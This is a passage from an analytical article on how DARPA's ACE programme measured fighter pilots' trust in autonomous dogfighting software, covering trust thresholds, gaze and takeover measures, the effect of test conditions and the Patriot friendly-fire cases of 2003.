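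They also drew a second curve, the trust threshold, for how much trust the situation demanded. In this model, a person takes over when the threshold exceeds trust, either because trust has fallen or because the threshold has risen. While taxiing, pilots sometimes took over because the software accelerated and braked more gently than they would have. In Wang and colleagues' example, the pilot's impatience raised the threshold while trust stayed fairly steady, so it would be wrong to count that takeover as a loss of trust.

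The threshold also explains the behavior of the dutiful pilot in the earlier example. If a pilot's trust is 0.8 and the situation requires 0.6, the pilot doesn't need to keep checking. If the pilot believes a dogfight requires 0.9, the same trust is not enough. ACE's gaze and takeover measures respond to the difference between trust and threshold, so they can't show which of the two has changed.

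During takeoff, the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengaged the software, and in cruise it moved away. Hand position could be a useful extra measure for ACE because a hovering hand is a stronger sign of doubt than a glance and happens much more often than a takeover. But its meaning depends on who has to rescue the aircraft. Ribbit's pilots had to do so themselves, while an evaluation pilot in an L-29 had a safety pilot in front.

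The trust curves are unsuitable as a benchmark for ACE. The pilots and engineers drew them from memory and from the recordings, taking into account the number and timing of disengagements and the pilots' body language, so any agreement between the curves and the takeovers is partly circular. The flights also had no opponent and no mission task. Five of the seven authors worked for Ribbit.

### What the test conditions do to the inference

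The Ribbit pilots reacted to who was in control as well as to what the aircraft did. On flights that deliberately rocked the aeroplane to measure its stability, they accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the software was, even though they knew the software was more precise. This matters for ACE's simulated autonomy because a pilot who knows that a person is moving the controls may accept turns from the "agent" that would be alarming from software.

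A human at the controls could raise a pilot's trust ratings most when the agent flies dangerously, because that is when having a human there matters most. Suppose a pilot alone with real software would rate their trust in it at 8 out of 10 when it flies well and 3 when it flies dangerously. If the human added one point to both ratings, the difference would still be five points, so the bias would cancel out when researchers compared the pilot's own flights. If the human instead raised only the lower rating, from 3 to 6, the researchers would see the right direction but a much smaller change. Simulated autonomy is therefore better suited to testing whether a measure responds to the agent's decisions than to finding out how strongly it responds.

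The safety pilot creates a related problem, since a calm evaluation pilot may be trusting the person in the front seat rather than the autonomy. Live flight still adds a physical risk that no simulator has, because a crash would hurt the pilot no matter who was responsible for preventing it. The hovering hands in Ribbit's aeroplane suggest that people act differently in the phases of flight where a mistake would be hardest to recover from. The advantage of a simulator is that researchers can let an agent lose or crash without hurting anyone. A result that appeared in both settings would be much more convincing than one from either alone.

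Nobody fired at the ACE pilots, which could have changed their behaviour in either direction. A pilot with a missile on the way might watch the agent constantly, or might be too busy to watch it at all. Researchers can reasonably reply that they can't shoot at participants, that air forces also train and assess pilots in mock fights, and that pilots care about winning those. These points are a fair defence of comparing one mock fight with another, but they don't help predict how often pilots would take over in a war.

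The main difficulty with small samples is telling rival explanations apart. If nine pilots looked outside for five different reasons, there would be fewer than two pilots per reason on average. But a single pilot who watches the fight constantly, praises the agent and does the mission well would be enough to show that looking outside doesn't always mean distrust. Studies outside ACE were not much larger, with 17, 22, 24 and 28 participants, so ACE's samples were small but not unusual for the field.

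Test pilots are a narrow group, but most of the available alternatives are less like the pilots DARPA had in mind. Scielzo and Lin found that their pilots were more inclined to trust technology than the non-pilots, scoring 3.96 against 3.58 on a five-point scale. The pilots were also about 17 years older on average, so flying experience may not explain the difference. Whatever the reason, drone operators and novices are poor substitutes for squadron pilots. The gaze model did not work across people, which suggests that even the test pilots' results apply only partly to other pilots. A squadron could adopt the cross-check ratio, but would probably have to establish each pilot's normal value.

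### Whether the pilots were right to rely on the agent

To find out whether pilots' trust follows the agent's quality, researchers have to change that quality while keeping the rest of the situation as similar as they can. Most of ACE's published flight studies changed something else:

| Study | What the researchers varied | Did the automation's reliability change by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| **Highland and colleagues** | Nine live-flight vignettes | The public abstract doesn't mention it |
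| **Lyons and colleagues** | The opponent's difficulty | No |
| **Smith and Schnell** | The attention aid, on or off | The public abstract doesn't mention it |
| **ACE simulator trial, May 2021** | Fights set up to go well or badly for the pilot | Partly |
| **Ranes and colleagues** | 70 or 90 percent reliability | Yes |
| **Gibbs and colleagues** | Good or poor flight paths | Yes |
| **Scielzo and Lin** | Accurate or misleading recommendations | Yes |

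A stronger opponent differs from a worse agent because it also makes the fight harder for the pilot. Suppose the agent would beat a weak opponent 90 percent of the time and a strong one 50 percent of the time, while the pilot would win 80 percent and 35 percent of those fights. Pilots may well rate the agent's flying lower against the strong opponent, but the agent is still the better choice in both fights. If pilots took over more often against the strong opponent, a measure based on takeovers would correctly record less reliance, even though taking over would be a mistake.

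The simulator trial that Halpern watched came closest to a proper test, because the researchers knew which fights put the pilot in danger. But nobody has published the gaze or workload data for the two kinds of fight. Those data could show whether pilots watched more closely when the agent was flying badly or watched every fight equally closely.

Researchers can vary a system's reliability in the field, but doing so is awkward. In a live-fire event that Mezzacappa and colleagues describe, 18 soldiers used drones to drop training rounds. The researchers split the soldiers into three groups, and the system performed with a different level of success for each. The event ended when all three drones were broken. The paper doesn't report how trust differed between the groups.

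The size of the change in reliability matters too. Ranes and colleagues' aviators used the automation about equally at 70 and 90 percent reliability. By Lee and See's strict standard, this may be poor calibration if their trust didn't change either. But if an aviator doing four jobs at once would get only 60 percent right by hand, the automation would be the better choice at both levels, and using it equally would be correct under SoarTech's three-probability rule. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels may have seemed good enough. A test of whether reliance is warranted therefore needs an agent that is sometimes better than the pilot and sometimes worse, and a measure of how well the pilot does by hand.

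*Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) gives a wartime example of what can happen when people trust a system with a good record. In 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged in Iraq. It also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three airmen. Before the war, the Army had tested the system with hundreds of simulated aircraft trajectories and tens of passes by real aircraft. During the war, friendly aircraft made tens of thousands of flights, many with features that had never come up in testing.

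In both cases the operators had time to examine the track, see that it wasn't a missile and stop the engagement. They didn't, and Razin and Alexander attribute this to training that had taught them to trust the system rather than question unusual information. If those operators had worn ACE's sensors, the recordings might have shown calm people who seldom checked the system and never took over, both in these engagements and in the nine correct interceptions.
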